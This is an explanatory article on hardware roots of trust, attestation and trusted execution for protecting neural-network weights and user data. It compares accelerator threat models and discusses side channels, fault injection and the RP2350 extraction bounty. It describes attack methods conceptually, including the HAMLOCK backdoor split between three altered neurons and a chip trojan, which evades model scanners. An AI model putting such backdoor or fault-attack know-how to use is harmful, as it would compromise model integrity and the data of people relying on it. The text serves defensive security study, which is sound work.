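# Hardware roots of trust for deployed neural networks, and the assumption that nobody probes the chip

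## What does a hardware root of trust promise a neural network?

A hardware root of trust is a small part of a chip, usually a secret key and some fixed logic. The security of the rest of the machine depends on this part working correctly. For a neural network, it helps keep the trained model and its users' data secret on a computer that somebody else controls, and it lets people check remotely which software that computer loaded. NIST, the US standards institute, defines it in its *roots of trust* glossary entry as "a starting point that is implicitly trusted". Every other check in the machine starts from this part, which nothing in the machine checks.

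Four parties are involved when a company runs its trained model on a machine it does not own. The company holds the weights (the numbers produced by training) and the architecture (the layout of operations that uses them). A user sends data and gets predictions back. An operator, often a cloud provider, runs the machine. The chip's maker may have finished its work years earlier, without knowing about the model.

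In a cloud service, the most obvious threat is the operator. Its administrators and its hypervisor (the software that divides one machine among many customers) work at a level below everything the model's owner installs. Cohere's *Security Model*, the documentation for a commercial hosted service, says the infrastructure provider can read anything in host memory unless special hardware prevents it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper from a security company and the developer of the Claude models, also considers that any party might try to steal the others' secrets. A hospital may want to hide its scans from both the model's owner and the cloud provider. The provider also has a reason to take part, since it can then host customers who would never give it unencrypted data.

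A customer who buys a device becomes both its operator and its user, and also the model owner's main suspect. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues for the internet standards body IETF, describes a manufacturer that ships devices containing a machine learning model and wants to hide the model's details from attackers, "potentially the customer themselves". The customer's data is less of a problem here because it need not leave the customer's premises.

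Everyone in either arrangement has to trust the chip's maker. The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, lists the manufacturer and its supply chain among the possible attackers, because someone there could obtain copies of the keys inside the hardware. It also notes that the technology isn't designed to resist these attackers.

### What needs protecting

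Security engineers sort protection goals into confidentiality (nobody unauthorised reads it), integrity (nobody changes it undetected) and availability (it is there when needed). Lee, Ashok and colleagues (2024), in *Secure Machine Learning Hardware*, apply all three to chips that run neural networks. For the assets in this story the match looks roughly like this:

| Asset | Confidentiality | Integrity |
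| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights | The owner's main concern: whoever copies them has the model | Small changes to them can alter predictions drastically |
| Architecture | Also the owner's concern, since it helps a rival build a working copy | A changed layout is a different model |
| Inputs | The user's concern, for example with health records | The user wants a prediction about the data actually sent |
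| Outputs | The user's concern, since a diagnosis is as private as the scan | The user acts on them |
| Identity of the model that ran | Usually no secret | The user wants the agreed model, not a cheaper or altered one |

The table has no column for availability because the hardware normally offers none. The Confidential Computing Consortium, the industry group behind much of the field's vocabulary, puts denial of service outside its threat model in *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), because whoever runs the machine can switch it off. Protection can also make availability worse. ANSSI observes that an owner who keeps the decryption keys on a second company's servers has an outage whenever either company, or the link between them, goes down. An outage is an annoyance in a chat assistant but may be dangerous in a car, where the designer has to ensure availability by other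 means.

Ordinary encryption protects the weights on a disk and the prompt on the network, but both must be decrypted before a chip can multiply the weights by the inputs. Methods for computing on encrypted data exist, but in 2025 Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged them too immature for the scale and speed that AI inference requires. So the weights have to be readable somewhere, and the design problem is to make that place as small and as hard to enter as possible.

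A hardware root of trust usually protects a neural network through a trusted execution environment, or TEE, a part of a processor that runs code and holds data shielded from the rest of the machine, including its operating system. The Confidential Computing Consortium defines a TEE by three properties: outsiders cannot view the data in use inside it, alter that data, or alter the code. The protection has to be in hardware because each layer of a computer can subvert the layers above it. An operating system can read any program's memory, and a hypervisor can read the operating system's, so a defence against both must sit below them.

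### What "trusted" means

In security engineering, a part is trusted when its failure would break the security claim, whether or not it deserves that trust. A disk of encrypted weights is untrusted in this sense, because the weights stay secret even if someone steals the disk, as long as nobody breaks the cipher or gets the key. The firmware that handles the decrypted weights is trusted, even if nobody has reviewed it. Birkholz and colleagues similarly describe trust as a choice one makes about a system, and trustworthiness as a quality of the system that can inform that choice.

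The trusted parts together make up the trusted computing base, which ANSSI divides into two parts. The chip's manufacturer supplies the first, which consists of the processor, its memory controller and encryption engine, and the firmware that runs on them. The second is the software that the customer loads into the TEE. A smaller base leaves fewer places for a fatal bug, and much of the appeal of a TEE is that it removes the operator's hypervisor and host operating system from the base.

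The root of trust is the bottom of this base. Birkholz and colleagues use the term mostly for components that someone, usually the manufacturer, has to vouch for because the device produces no evidence about them. The value of that assurance is open to question. ANSSI pointed out in October 2025 that none of the main server platforms, from AMD, Arm and Intel, had been evaluated under Common Criteria, the international certification scheme for security products. Confidence in them rested on the vendors' documentation and on outside researchers looking for vulnerabilities. Most designs also assume that an attacker can neither read nor change the inside of the chip.

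### From a fused key to a decrypted model

The chain starts in the factory, where the manufacturer gives each chip its own random secret, typically by blowing microscopic fuses that nobody can reset. The CHIPS Alliance's documentation for Caliptra, an open design for a root of trust inside data-centre chips, lists a 512-bit seed for the device secret, stored in obfuscated form, and a 384-bit hash of the manufacturer's public key. (A hash is a short fingerprint of some data. With a good hash function, it is infeasible to find different data with the same fingerprint.) The chip can derive a signing key pair from the secret. The private key stays inside the chip, and the manufacturer signs a certificate for the public key so that anyone can later recognise a signature from a genuine device.

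When the chip powers on, it first runs code from read-only memory, which no later software can edit. This code performs secure boot. It loads the first firmware image and the vendor's public key, hashes the key, and compares the result with the hash stored in the fuses. If the hashes match, it uses the key to check the vendor's signature on the image, and runs the image only if the signature is valid.

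A valid signature doesn't show which version of the firmware is running, though. The vendor may have signed dozens of versions, some with known flaws, and a remote party needs to know which one the device has loaded. Measurement provides this information. Before it hands over control, the read-only code also hashes the firmware image and records the result. In an example from Birkholz and colleagues, the read-only code measures the bootloader, which then measures the operating system's kernel. Each layer hashes the next one before starting it, and no layer may be able to edit the record about itself. Measurement reports bad code but doesn't stop it, as secure boot does, and a device can have either feature without the other.

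One widely used scheme ties the measurements directly to the keys. The Trusted Computing Group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024), a specification from an industry standards body, covers the hardware for it. The chip combines its unique device secret (UDS) with the measurement of the first firmware to produce a new secret, the compound device identifier (CDI). In simplified form:

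CDI = KDF(UDS, H(firmware))

Here H is the hash function and KDF is a key derivation function, which mixes its inputs into a key that reveals nothing about them. In the version that the Android Open Source Project's *Device Identifier Composition Engine* page describes, the process then repeats for the next layer with the CDI in place of the UDS, and each layer signs a certificate containing the measurement of the layer above it.

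Attestation lets a distant party check these records. The party's server, called the verifier, sends a random number it has never used before, and the chip must include that number in its reply so that an operator can't pass off last month's report as today's. The reply is a report that, according to ANSSI, contains measurements of the running software, information about the hardware such as the processor model, firmware version and a unique identifier, and a signature bound to the chip's protected keys. The verifier follows the certificates back to the manufacturer, then compares the measurements with a list of approved values.

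In the reference design from Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the encrypted weights can be kept on any storage, and a separate key server holds the key that decrypts them. The software inside the TEE generates a temporary key pair and puts the public key into the signed report. If the report passes, the server encrypts the model's key with that public key and sends it back. An eavesdropper who records the exchange can't decrypt the model's key, because the matching private key exists only inside the TEE. The software uses that private key to recover the model's key, then decrypts the weights and starts answering requests.

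The choice of who runs the key server can undo all of this. If the cloud provider runs it, the provider can technically use the key itself, and an intruder who takes over the owner's administrator account may need only a small policy edit to do the same. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe both failures.

Users can make the same check by examining the report before they send a prompt, then encrypting the prompt so that only the attested software can decrypt it. The measurement in the report is useful to them only if they know what the measured code does, which the owner may already know. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore want every party to be able to audit the source code, and suggest a build process that anyone can repeat to get the identical binary. ANSSI found that no cloud provider let customers audit the full chain for confidential virtual machines (whole virtual machines inside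 a TEE), partly because providers often supply the first firmware themselves and keep it closed.

Some customers turn on the hardware protection but skip attestation. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *3 Degrees of Confidential Computing* (2026) does not count this as confidential computing, because without attestation nothing prevents secrets from being released to a machine that is misconfigured or already compromised.

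### A changed firmware image

Suppose a company sells a medical scanner with an encrypted model on its drive. The approved firmware has a measurement beginning 9f3a, and the company's key server releases the model's key to devices that report this value. A customer who wants the weights edits the firmware to copy them to a memory stick after decryption. The edit is only a few bytes long, but the new measurement is completely different and begins 41c0.

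With secure boot on, the edited firmware won't start, because the vendor's signature no longer matches the image. Suppose the customer gets past that check, perhaps with a stolen signing key, and the firmware starts. The read-only code has already hashed it and signed a certificate containing the value 41c0. The key server doesn't find that value on its list, so it doesn't release the key. The scanner works, but the drive's contents stay encrypted.

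The edited firmware can't convincingly report 9f3a, because the report would need a signature from the approved firmware's key. The edited firmware's CDI comes from a different hash, so its keys are different, and it can't derive the approved ones because the read-only code blocks access to the device secret before the firmware starts. The change of keys also protects anything the old firmware stored under its own keys. The Trusted Computing Group describes this as the device automatically re-keying itself when malicious code appears.

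That description holds only for code that changes before the measurement. An attacker who leaves the image unchanged and exploits a bug in it after start-up still gets the approved measurement and keys, and the Confidential Computing Consortium says attestation will not detect this. If the previous version of the scanner's firmware had such a bug and the key server still lists its measurement, the customer can reinstall that version, pass every check and then break in. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this a "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" attack ("enclave" is another word for a TEE). To prevent it, someone has to do the tedious work of removing old versions from the list as soon as their flaws become known.

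### Which model ran, and whether it is any good

Attestation does not always show which model ran. In the design from Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the measured program is a generic loader that can run many different models, so its measurement identifies only the loader, not the weights. To prove the model's identity to a user, the loader must also hash the weights it loads and include that hash in the signed report, or the designers must bind the weights to the software in some other way. Otherwise, an operator could run the approved loader with a cheaper model, and the user's check would still pass.

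With the step in place, the user learns that a particular set of weights ran in a particular program on a genuine chip. This is useful but narrow, since a model that misreads one scan in five still has a valid hash. So does a model trained on poisoned data, if the poisoning happened before the owner took the measurement. ANSSI makes the equivalent point about ordinary software, noting that confidential computing does not fix weak passwords or injection flaws in an application.

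Deceptive inputs get through for the same reason. Lee and colleagues cite work in which a small amount of noise in the input dramatically changes a network's prediction. If the noise enters during transmission or in memory, integrity protection can detect it. If the noise is already on, say, a road sign when the camera photographs it, the chip receives exactly the data the camera sent, and the approved model runs correctly but gives the wrong answer.

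## What may the attacker do, and what is assumed impossible?

Secure boot and the key server stop a customer who edits the scanner's firmware, but not one who reads the device secret out of the silicon, because that customer can compute the approved keys and sign any report. Most designers of secure chips assume that no customer will read the secret this way.

A threat model lists what an attacker can and cannot do. Under the usual threat model for secure chips, called the trusted-chip assumption, the attacker can read and change anything outside the chip package, including the operating system, the memory and every wire on the board, but can neither observe nor alter what is inside it. Designers rule out access to the inside because they would otherwise have nowhere safe to decrypt the weights.

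### Copy protection and the single trusted chip

The assumption grew out of the fight against software piracy. *Architectural Support for Copy and Tamper Resistant Software* (Lie, Thekkath and colleagues, 2000) proposed XOM, short for execute-only memory, a processor that runs programs its owner cannot read. Each processor holds a private key. A publisher encrypts a program with a session key, then encrypts the session key with the processor's public key, so only that processor can recover it. Inside the chip, the processor tags every value the program produces and stops other programs from reading it. The processor encrypts values before sending them to main memory, because Lie and colleagues assumed that an attacker could electrically probe anything outside the chip. *Implementing an Untrusted Operating System on Trusted Hardware* (Lie, Thekkath and Horowitz) later stated that "only the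 processor is trusted".

XOM's attacker is the person who bought the computer, much like the attacker faced by later devices that hide a model from their customer. Lie and colleagues also saw that encryption alone would not stop this person from tampering with memory. The attacker can insert made-up ciphertext (spoofing), move valid ciphertext to a different address (splicing), or restore a value that was previously valid at the same address (replay). A message authentication code, a short tag that only the holder of a key can compute, detects spoofing, and also detects splicing if the tag covers the address. Replay is harder to detect because the old value comes with a correct tag for the correct address.

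The AEGIS processor of 2003 adopted XOM's security model and closed this gap. *The aegis Processor Architecture for Tamper-Evident and Tamper-Resistant Processing*, by Suh, Clarke and colleagues, is probably the clearest early statement of the assumption that the processor's internal state "cannot be tampered with or observed directly by physical means". The paper also requires that a load from an address return the value the processor most recently stored there, a property called freshness. Replaying an older value violates it.

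*Author Retrospective AEGIS* (Suh, Fletcher and colleagues, 2014) argued a decade later that trusting exactly one chip had worked well in practice. It contrasted this with Intel's TXT, a security technology that relied on both the main processor and a separate security chip from another company. Attackers broke TXT by probing or tampering with the bus between the two chips. Intel's next design, SGX, did not use the separate chip.

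AEGIS, by Suh, Clarke and colleagues, suggested keeping the chip's secret in a tamper-sensing enclosure or deriving it from a physical random function, a circuit whose output depends on tiny accidental variations in manufacturing. The assumption that the inside of the chip is safe therefore originally depended on engineers paying for such protection.

### Off the chip, on the chip, and before the chip exists

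Lee and colleagues sort attacks on accelerators (chips specialised for neural network arithmetic) into three scenarios according to what the attacker can reach.

An attacker limited to off-chip parts can access the memory and the bus that connects it to the chip. They can pull out a memory module and read it in another machine, because the contents linger briefly after the power goes off. By probing the bus, they can see each transfer's data and address, and whether it is a read or a write.

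An attacker with physical access to the chip can get information from the accelerator's side channels, such as its power use and electromagnetic radiation, which vary with the data being processed. The attacker can also disturb the chip's clock or voltage to cause errors, or open the package and probe the circuits inside.

In the remaining scenario, somebody adds a malicious circuit, or hardware trojan, during design or manufacture. The chip then does something its designer didn't intend and doesn't know about.

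Under the trusted-chip assumption, the attacker can carry out off-chip attacks but not attacks on the chip itself. Power measurements are hard to place in this division. Lee and colleagues class them as attacks on the chip because they reveal what happens inside it, but an attacker can clip a probe to the supply line without opening the package. The attacker may not even need physical access, since Lee and colleagues cite attacks that read power use through a software monitoring interface. Threat models therefore tend to exclude power and radiation in a separate sentence. The boundary of the trusted chip is also somewhat unclear, because some GPU threat models include memory sealed into the same package, although it is a separate piece of silicon.

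### What five accelerator designs concede

Researchers who build protected accelerators have kept the AEGIS model and changed the details. Two designs come from a group at Cornell University. Hua, Umar and colleagues (2020), in *MgX*, describe a way to protect an accelerator's external memory, and Hua, Umar and colleagues (2020), in *GuardNN*, a complete accelerator that takes orders from a host computer it doesn't trust. The three newer designs share a lead author in Hong Kong. They appear in work by Xuan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SeDA*, by Xuan, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Secure and Efficient DNN Accelerators via Hardware-Software Co-Design*, and by Xuan, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scheduling Exploration for Secure DNN Accelerators*, whose design has the name Seculor. Their threat models compare like this:

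| What the attacker might use | MgX (2020) | GuardNN (2020) | SeDA (2025) | Co-design (2026) | Seculor (2026) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Host software | Granted | Granted, including the commands it sends | Granted in general terms, as "software attacks" | Granted in general terms, as malicious software | Granted in general terms, as "software attacks" |
| Memory contents | Granted | Granted | Granted | Granted, with replay spelled out | Granted |
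| Bus traffic | Granted | Granted | Granted | Granted, with replay spelled out | Granted |
| Access patterns | No mention | Visible, but independent of inputs and weights | No mention | No mention | No mention |
| Power and radiation | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded as a way to infer the architecture | Excluded as a way to infer the architecture | Excluded as a way to infer the architecture |
| Chip internals | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
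| Manufacture | No mention, though the maker embeds the key | Trusted maker required | No mention | No mention | No mention |
| Status of the architecture | Public | Public | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

The five designs make the same assumptions about memory, wires and chip internals, but they differ on the network's architecture. Hua and colleagues declare the layout public in both papers, so working it out does not count as a break. The Hong Kong papers leave its status open and only exclude power and radiation as ways of inferring it. But memory encryption hides values and leaves addresses visible, so an attacker on the bus can see roughly how much data each layer reads and writes without measuring power. None of the five designs guarantees that the layout stays secret, and only the two from 2020 come with a warning about this.

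The wording in the Hong Kong papers has another gap. Taken literally, it excludes power measurements aimed at the architecture but doesn't mention those aimed at the weights. Presumably the general assumption that nobody can directly observe the chip's internal state covers the weights.

GuardNN is the only one of the five whose threat model covers access patterns. GuardNN argues that a typical network reads and writes the same addresses in the same order whatever the input, so an attacker who watches the addresses learns nothing about the data. The claim is limited to accelerators without dynamic pruning, a technique that skips calculations a particular input makes unnecessary. MgX does support dynamic pruning. When Hua and colleagues tried one such method on the image classifier ResNet-50, the number of accesses ranged from about 1.94 million to 2.24 million depending on the picture. An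 attacker who counts the accesses therefore learns something about the picture, though perhaps not much. Access patterns also vary with the input in mixture-of-experts language models, which send each piece of text through only some of their weights.

The papers mostly justify the assumption that nobody can get inside the chip by citing earlier work. MgX follows what Hua and colleagues call the typical threat model for secure processors, and SeDA, by Xuan and colleagues, cites MgX for its threat model. None of the five threat models includes the tamper-sensing enclosure that the AEGIS team envisioned. The 2026 co-design paper, also by Xuan and colleagues, comes closest by crediting "tamper-resistant design principles", but it doesn't specify which ones. The assumption may still be true, but the citations lead back to a convention and provide no measurement of how hard the chip is to open.

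### Secret answers and correct answers

A chip can guarantee a correct result without keeping data private, or the reverse. The AEGIS processor already offered a choice of protections. Its tamper-evident mode detects any interference with a program but hides nothing, while its private and tamper-resistant mode adds encryption. Suh and colleagues illustrate the tamper-evident mode with SETI@home, which used volunteers' computers to search for alien radio signals. The organisers had to guard against volunteers who returned false results, but they did not need to keep the radio data secret.

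GuardNN offers privacy without integrity, which an ordinary processor can't easily do. The program inside a normal TEE is allowed to output unencrypted results, so an attacker who changes the program can make it output the secrets. The processor therefore has to protect the program's integrity to keep the data private. GuardNN's accelerator has no instruction that outputs secrets unencrypted, so a malicious host can issue any instructions in any order and still get only ciphertext.

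Suppose a hospital sends an encrypted scan to a hosting company, whose GuardNN accelerator runs a diagnostic model with integrity protection switched off. The hosting company can't read the scan. It can spoil the diagnosis, though, and with some precision. GuardNN encrypts memory in counter mode, which combines the data with a secret pad by exclusive-or:

V = U ⊕ P

Here U is the data, P the pad and V the ciphertext. If the company flips one bit of V, the same bit of U comes out flipped after decryption. For example, a weight of 5 is stored as the eight-bit number 00000101. If the company flips the top bit of its ciphertext, the weight decrypts to 10000101, which the chip reads as −123. The company has damaged the weight without knowing either value, and the hospital receives a properly encrypted diagnosis from the damaged model.

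With integrity protection on, the accelerator would detect the change when it next read that weight. GuardNN also signs hashes of the input, the output, the weights and the sequence of instructions, so the hospital could check that the host had issued the right instructions.

### An ideal chip and a transparent one

Pass, Shi and Tramèr, in *Formal Abstractions for Attested Execution Secure Processors*, wrote down what a perfect secure processor would do, so that cryptographers could prove theorems about it. Their ideal machine starts with a key pair for the manufacturer, a public key mpk and a secret key msk, and a registry of the computers that contain a genuine chip. It then offers two operations, given here without some bookkeeping:

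install(prog): pick a random identifier eid and store prog under it with an empty memory mem.

resume(eid, inp): compute (outp, mem) := prog(inp, mem), then σ := Sign(msk; eid, prog, outp), and return outp and σ.

The owner of the computer chooses the program and the input, and sees the output and its signature σ. They can't see the program's memory, mem, or restore it to an earlier state, and they can't get a signature on an output that the program didn't produce. Since the owner sees both the input and the output, a program that handles somebody else's scan has to accept it encrypted and return the diagnosis encrypted.

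Assuming that the attacker can't return a program's memory to an earlier state lets the program enforce a limit on queries. Pass and colleagues give the example of a hospital that puts a sensitive database on a cloud server and wants to allow only a limited number of statistical queries. The program counts the queries in its memory and refuses to answer any more once it reaches the limit. They proved that no protocol can achieve this without hardware that keeps state, even with an idealised form of program obfuscation. A model owner could cap queries to a model in the same way. On a real machine with external memory, the cap would hold only if the attacker couldn't replay an old count.

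Even this perfect chip is weaker than a neutral referee whom everybody trusts. Pass and colleagues proved that if one of two parties has no such chip, the two can't compute a function of their private inputs with full security when other protocols run alongside, unless they have extra setup. The problem is that all programs share the manufacturer's key, so a party who receives a signed message can show it to an outsider as proof that some chip owner took part. This helps a user who wants evidence about a model, but harms a participant who needs to be able to deny taking part.

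Pass and colleagues don't claim that any processor on the market matches their ideal, and they leave it to each chip's maker to say which attackers it withstands. They also study a weaker machine, the transparent enclave, which they credit to Tramèr and colleagues. It works like the ideal one, except that the attacker sees everything the program does, including its memory (mem), and only the signing key stays secret.

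A transparent enclave leaks its data to its owner, but its signature still means that this program produced this output. This is enough for a commitment, in which one party fixes a value now and reveals it later, with no chance to change it in between. The party gives the value to the enclave on their own computer, and later has the enclave sign the value it received. The leak does no harm because the enclave's owner chose the value. The protocol that Pass and colleagues prove secure is more complicated, but the principle is the same. A company that runs its own neural network on its own machine could use a transparent enclave to prove to customers which model answered them. The leak reveals the weights, which the company already has, but also the customers' questions, so this use suits only questions that the company may see.

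On an ideal chip, the hosting company can do little more than learn when the hospital's scans arrive and refuse to process them. On a transparent chip, it can read the scan, the weights and the diagnosis, but it can't substitute a cheaper model or a different diagnosis without the hospital noticing. If the signing key leaks, the company can run any program on an ordinary computer and sign a report that describes the approved one. The key server then sends the company the model's key, and the hospital sends it the scan.

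In the formal model, all chips share one signing key, so a thief who steals it can impersonate any of them. Real manufacturers typically give each chip its own certified key, so a thief can impersonate only the chip whose key was stolen. That is still enough to obtain the weights, because any device on the key server's list will receive them.

### Are weights harder to steal than a key?

Most of the five threat models exclude power and radiation without giving a reason. In the MgX paper, however, Hua and colleagues write that they believe an attacker would find it far harder to recover weights, inputs or outputs accurately through physical side channels than to recover small cryptographic keys. They report no experiment to support this. Lee and colleagues give three reasons for the exclusion. Accelerators run on a fixed schedule without branches, so timing reveals only coarse facts such as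 how long a layer takes. Many arithmetic units work at once, so a probe picks up a mixture of all of them. A network also contains far more secret numbers than the 128 or 256 bits of a key.

The number of weights in a network is weaker protection than it seems, at least for small networks. Power attacks on AES, the standard cipher, usually recover the key one byte at a time, so a 128-bit key becomes 16 small problems. If an attacker could also recover weights one at a time, the work would grow in proportion to their number. If each weight took one second of computing, an invented but not absurd figure, a network with ten million weights would take about 116 days on one computer, or under three hours on a thousand. A language model with a hundred billion weights would take the same thousand computers about three years. Size therefore protects a huge model much more than a small one in a camera.

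All of this assumes that the attacker can isolate one weight's contribution to the signal, and parallelism is the better defence against that. GuardNN simulates a chip modelled on Google's first TPU, which has about 64,000 multiplying units. Inferring what one unit did from the whole chip's power use is a hard statistical problem. But the weights stay the same from one inference to the next, so the attacker can average over many runs to reduce the noise. The attacker also doesn't have to recover the weights exactly, as they would a key, because a network with slightly wrong weights often still works. The accelerator that the Cornell group extended runs networks whose weights have only six or eight bits.

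Lee and colleagues cite attacks that recovered model parameters through side channels and others that recovered user inputs, but they maintain that full recovery from an accelerator is difficult in practice. They add that many attackers target the architecture instead, which takes far less information to describe. The exclusion in the Hong Kong papers is therefore a little awkward, because it sets aside the side-channel attacks most likely to work.

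A bigger problem with the MgX argument is that the accelerator contains small cryptographic keys of its own. The encrypted weights sit in external memory, where the threat model already lets the attacker copy them. An attacker who can measure the chip's power use can target the engine that decrypts the memory, recover its key, and decrypt the copy, without untangling thousands of multiplications. Hua and colleagues' own comparison suggests that this is the easier attack. They also calculate that MgX could process 2⁵⁶ inputs before it had to change its memory key, which is safe for the cipher but may give the attacker a practically unlimited supply of power traces to average.

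So the size of the network can't justify the exclusion by itself. A designer would also have to harden the circuits that handle keys against power measurement, which is a smaller task than hardening the whole accelerator. The transparent enclave shows that protecting only the signing key is enough to preserve integrity. Keeping the weights private would also require protecting the memory key and the arithmetic units, where the weights appear unencrypted.

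The AEGIS team also assumed that programs were well written and didn't leak secrets through the memory addresses they used. In their retrospective, Suh and colleagues say they had in mind programs written by a trusted party, and concede that cloud users often never see the program that handles their data. They point to a later processor, Ascend, which keeps shuffling its memory so that the addresses reveal nothing. As of 2014, Ascend could run only a restricted range of programs and couldn't share its resources among users. GuardNN gets much of the same benefit with little overhead for ordinary networks, because the addresses these networks use don't depend on the data.

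### A backdoor with half of it in the chip

GuardNN explicitly states that a trusted manufacturer must design and fabricate the accelerator and embed its key securely. The other four designs need this just as much. Lee and colleagues explain that this assumption can fail because chip designers buy circuit blocks from other companies and send the finished design to an outside factory, and the usual tests can miss a trojan that activates only rarely.

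*HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) shows what such a trojan could do to a neural network. The attack is a backdoor, which makes the network give a wrong answer the attacker chose whenever a trigger, such as a small red square, appears in the image. An ordinary backdoor sits entirely in the weights, and defenders have tools that look for the path from the trigger to the wrong answer, but HAMLOCK splits this path between the model and the chip.

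The attacker alters at most three neurons in the model and, in the simplest version, only one, in the first layer. The attacker sets that neuron's weights to zero everywhere except where the trigger will appear, so the rest of the image can't influence it, and tunes it to produce an unusually high value when the trigger is present. The model does nothing further with this value. On an unmodified chip, it classifies even images with the red square trigger correctly.

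The rest of the attack is in the hardware. One trojan circuit monitors either the sign bit or the eight exponent bits of the altered neuron's value. When those bits indicate that the trigger is present, a second circuit changes the exponents of the network's final scores so that the attacker's chosen class scores highest. The attack succeeded every time on three standard sets of test images, with a negligible loss of accuracy on normal images, and almost every time on the larger ImageNet collection. Tools that look for backdoors in the model didn't detect it. The extra circuits added as little as 0.01% to the chip's area and power use.

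Amgain and colleagues also call the trojan undetectable, but they didn't test any hardware detection methods. They argue that a tester trying inputs would be very unlikely to find the trigger, and that normal differences between chips would hide the extra power use. Both points are plausible, but the experiments support only the claim about model scanners, not the one about chip testing.

Attestation doesn't help much here. Suppose the victim downloads a model that the attacker has already altered, checks it, finds nothing and has it built into a chip. The hash of the weights is correct because the victim approved these weights, and the signature is genuine because the chip is. In the notation of Pass and colleagues, the chip signs an outp that is not the result of running prog. If the victim trained the model and the manufacturer altered it afterwards, an honest hash of the weights would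 reveal the change, but the manufacturer could build the chip to report the old hash.

HAMLOCK needs an attacker who knows where in the chip the altered neuron's value will appear. This is realistic for a custom chip, or for a reprogrammable one that a contractor configures for a particular model, but much less so for a general-purpose accelerator finished before the model existed. A trojan that leaks the device's signing key would not need this knowledge and would work against every model the chip runs.

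## Where does tampering end and probing of the chip begin?

Under the trusted-chip assumption, the boundary between tampering and probing is the package, the shell that encloses the silicon. Tampering changes what reaches the chip from outside, such as firmware or memory contents, while probing means opening the package to read or alter the circuits. The division is less clean in practice, because some of the cheapest physical attacks change a chip's internal state through a power pin without opening the package, and other attacks open the package without touching the wiring.

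### Three classes of physical attack

Researchers used to sort physical attacks into non-invasive and invasive ones. Skorobogatov added a class between them in *Semi-Invasive Attacks*, a one-page definition from October 2001. In his Cambridge doctoral thesis, *Semi-invasive attacks* (2005), he then worked out what each class requires of the attacker.

A non-invasive attack leaves the chip's package intact. The attacker taps the chip's pins or plugs it into a test circuit, then measures its power use, radiation or timing, or disturbs its supply voltage or clock. Skorobogatov put the price of ordinary power-measurement equipment at a few thousand pounds. These attacks leave no marks, so the owner may never find out that a key has leaked and needs to be revoked.

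In a semi-invasive attack, the attacker opens the package to expose the silicon but leaves the passivation layer, the thin coating over the chip's wiring, intact and makes no electrical contact with the circuits. The usual tools are lasers and other light sources, and in 2005 an ordinary microscope with a photoflash or laser pointer attached could be enough. The hole in the package is easy to see afterwards, and a fault caused by the attack may also change the chip's memory irreversibly.

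An invasive attack goes through the passivation layer as well as the package. The attacker places needles on individual wires or uses a focused ion beam (FIB), a machine that images and cuts a surface with a stream of charged atoms. Skorobogatov estimated that a patient attacker could assemble a needle-probing station from second-hand parts for under £10,000, while a modern FIB cost nearly half a million pounds. The work takes hours or weeks in a laboratory and destroys the package, though the chip often keeps running after the needles are removed.

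The expensive attacks need less prior knowledge. Needle probing works in much the same way on many products, but a well-timed glitch requires a detailed understanding of the processor and its software. Attackers therefore often open one sample to learn how the chip works, then develop a cheap attack that doesn't require opening the package. In Skorobogatov's example, a pay-television pirate spends heavily to reverse engineer one access card, reads its program, finds the moment at which a glitch opens every channel, and sells a device that exploits it. Other pirates soon copy the device. A designer who says that only a rich attacker could open the chip therefore has to consider the cheap attacks that attacker might sell to others.

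### Closed packages and untouched wires

Suppose the scanner company's boot code contains an instruction that stops the machine when the firmware's signature is wrong. The customer briefly lowers the chip's supply voltage as the processor reaches that instruction. Transistors switch more slowly at a lower voltage, so some signals arrive late and the chip stores wrong values. Raspberry Pi's *Understanding RP2350's security features* says this can skip instructions or corrupt data. If the processor skips the instruction that stops the machine, the edited firmware runs.

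When a customer changes only something that enters the chip from outside, it looks like tampering. But if the chip then does something its design forbids, the trusted-chip assumption has been violated. Using an interposer, a small board between the processor and its memory, still counts as tampering because it affects only traffic outside the package.

In a laser attack, the attacker removes part of the package, usually from the back, because metal wiring blocks the light from the front, while infrared light passes through silicon. The light generates a small current in the transistors it hits and can switch them without anything touching the circuits. The rest of the chip keeps working normally.

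Electromagnetic pulses don't fit neatly into these classes either. Skorobogatov's 2001 definition lists electromagnetic fields among the semi-invasive tools, but a coil held over an unopened chip can cause a useful fault. The classes are a good guide to an attacker's budget but don't reliably show which attacks a threat model covers. A designer who assumes only that nobody will open the package still has to deal with glitches and power measurements. The broader assumption that nobody can observe or alter the chip's internal state excludes these attacks, but the chip needs some defence to make that assumption true.

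### A small chip with a bounty on its secret

The best public test of such defences in recent years involved the RP2350, a microcontroller that costs about a dollar. A microcontroller is a complete small computer on one chip, used in products such as badges, sensors and door locks. Raspberry Pi, a British computer maker, launched the RP2350 in August 2024 and offered $10,000 to the first person to extract a secret from it.

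The secret was a 128-bit value in one-time-programmable (OTP) memory, where a bit can change from 0 to 1 but never back. Organisers turned on secure boot, locked the chip down, and loaded signed firmware that blocked access to the secret. The RP2350 also has glitch detectors, which halt the chip when they sense a disturbance, and a coprocessor that checks whether the boot program runs its steps in the right order and inserts random delays. Nobody claimed the prize in the first month. Raspberry Pi's *30000 badges and still no hack* announced a doubled prize and an end-of-year deadline.

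Four valid entries arrived. Raspberry Pi paid all four in full and reported a fifth attack by Hextree, a security company that it had hired to evaluate the chip. Muench, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Security through Transparency*, a joint paper by people behind all five attacks, described them together:

| Attack | Class | Defence it got past | Fixed in the 2025 revision? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
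| False guard value (Cullen) | Roughly non-invasive: power fault at a supply pin, on a modified chip | Test reads that should expose a power fault | Yes |
| Forced restart (Muench) | Non-invasive: voltage glitch | Glitch detectors, random delays and hardened code | Yes |
| Double electromagnetic fault (Hextree) | Non-invasive by the state of the package | Glitch detectors and memory locks | Yes |
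| Laser fault (Courdesses) | Semi-invasive | Glitch detectors and the signature check | Yes |
| Fuse reading (IOActive) | Invasive | Memory locks, and the belief that nobody could see the stored bits | No |

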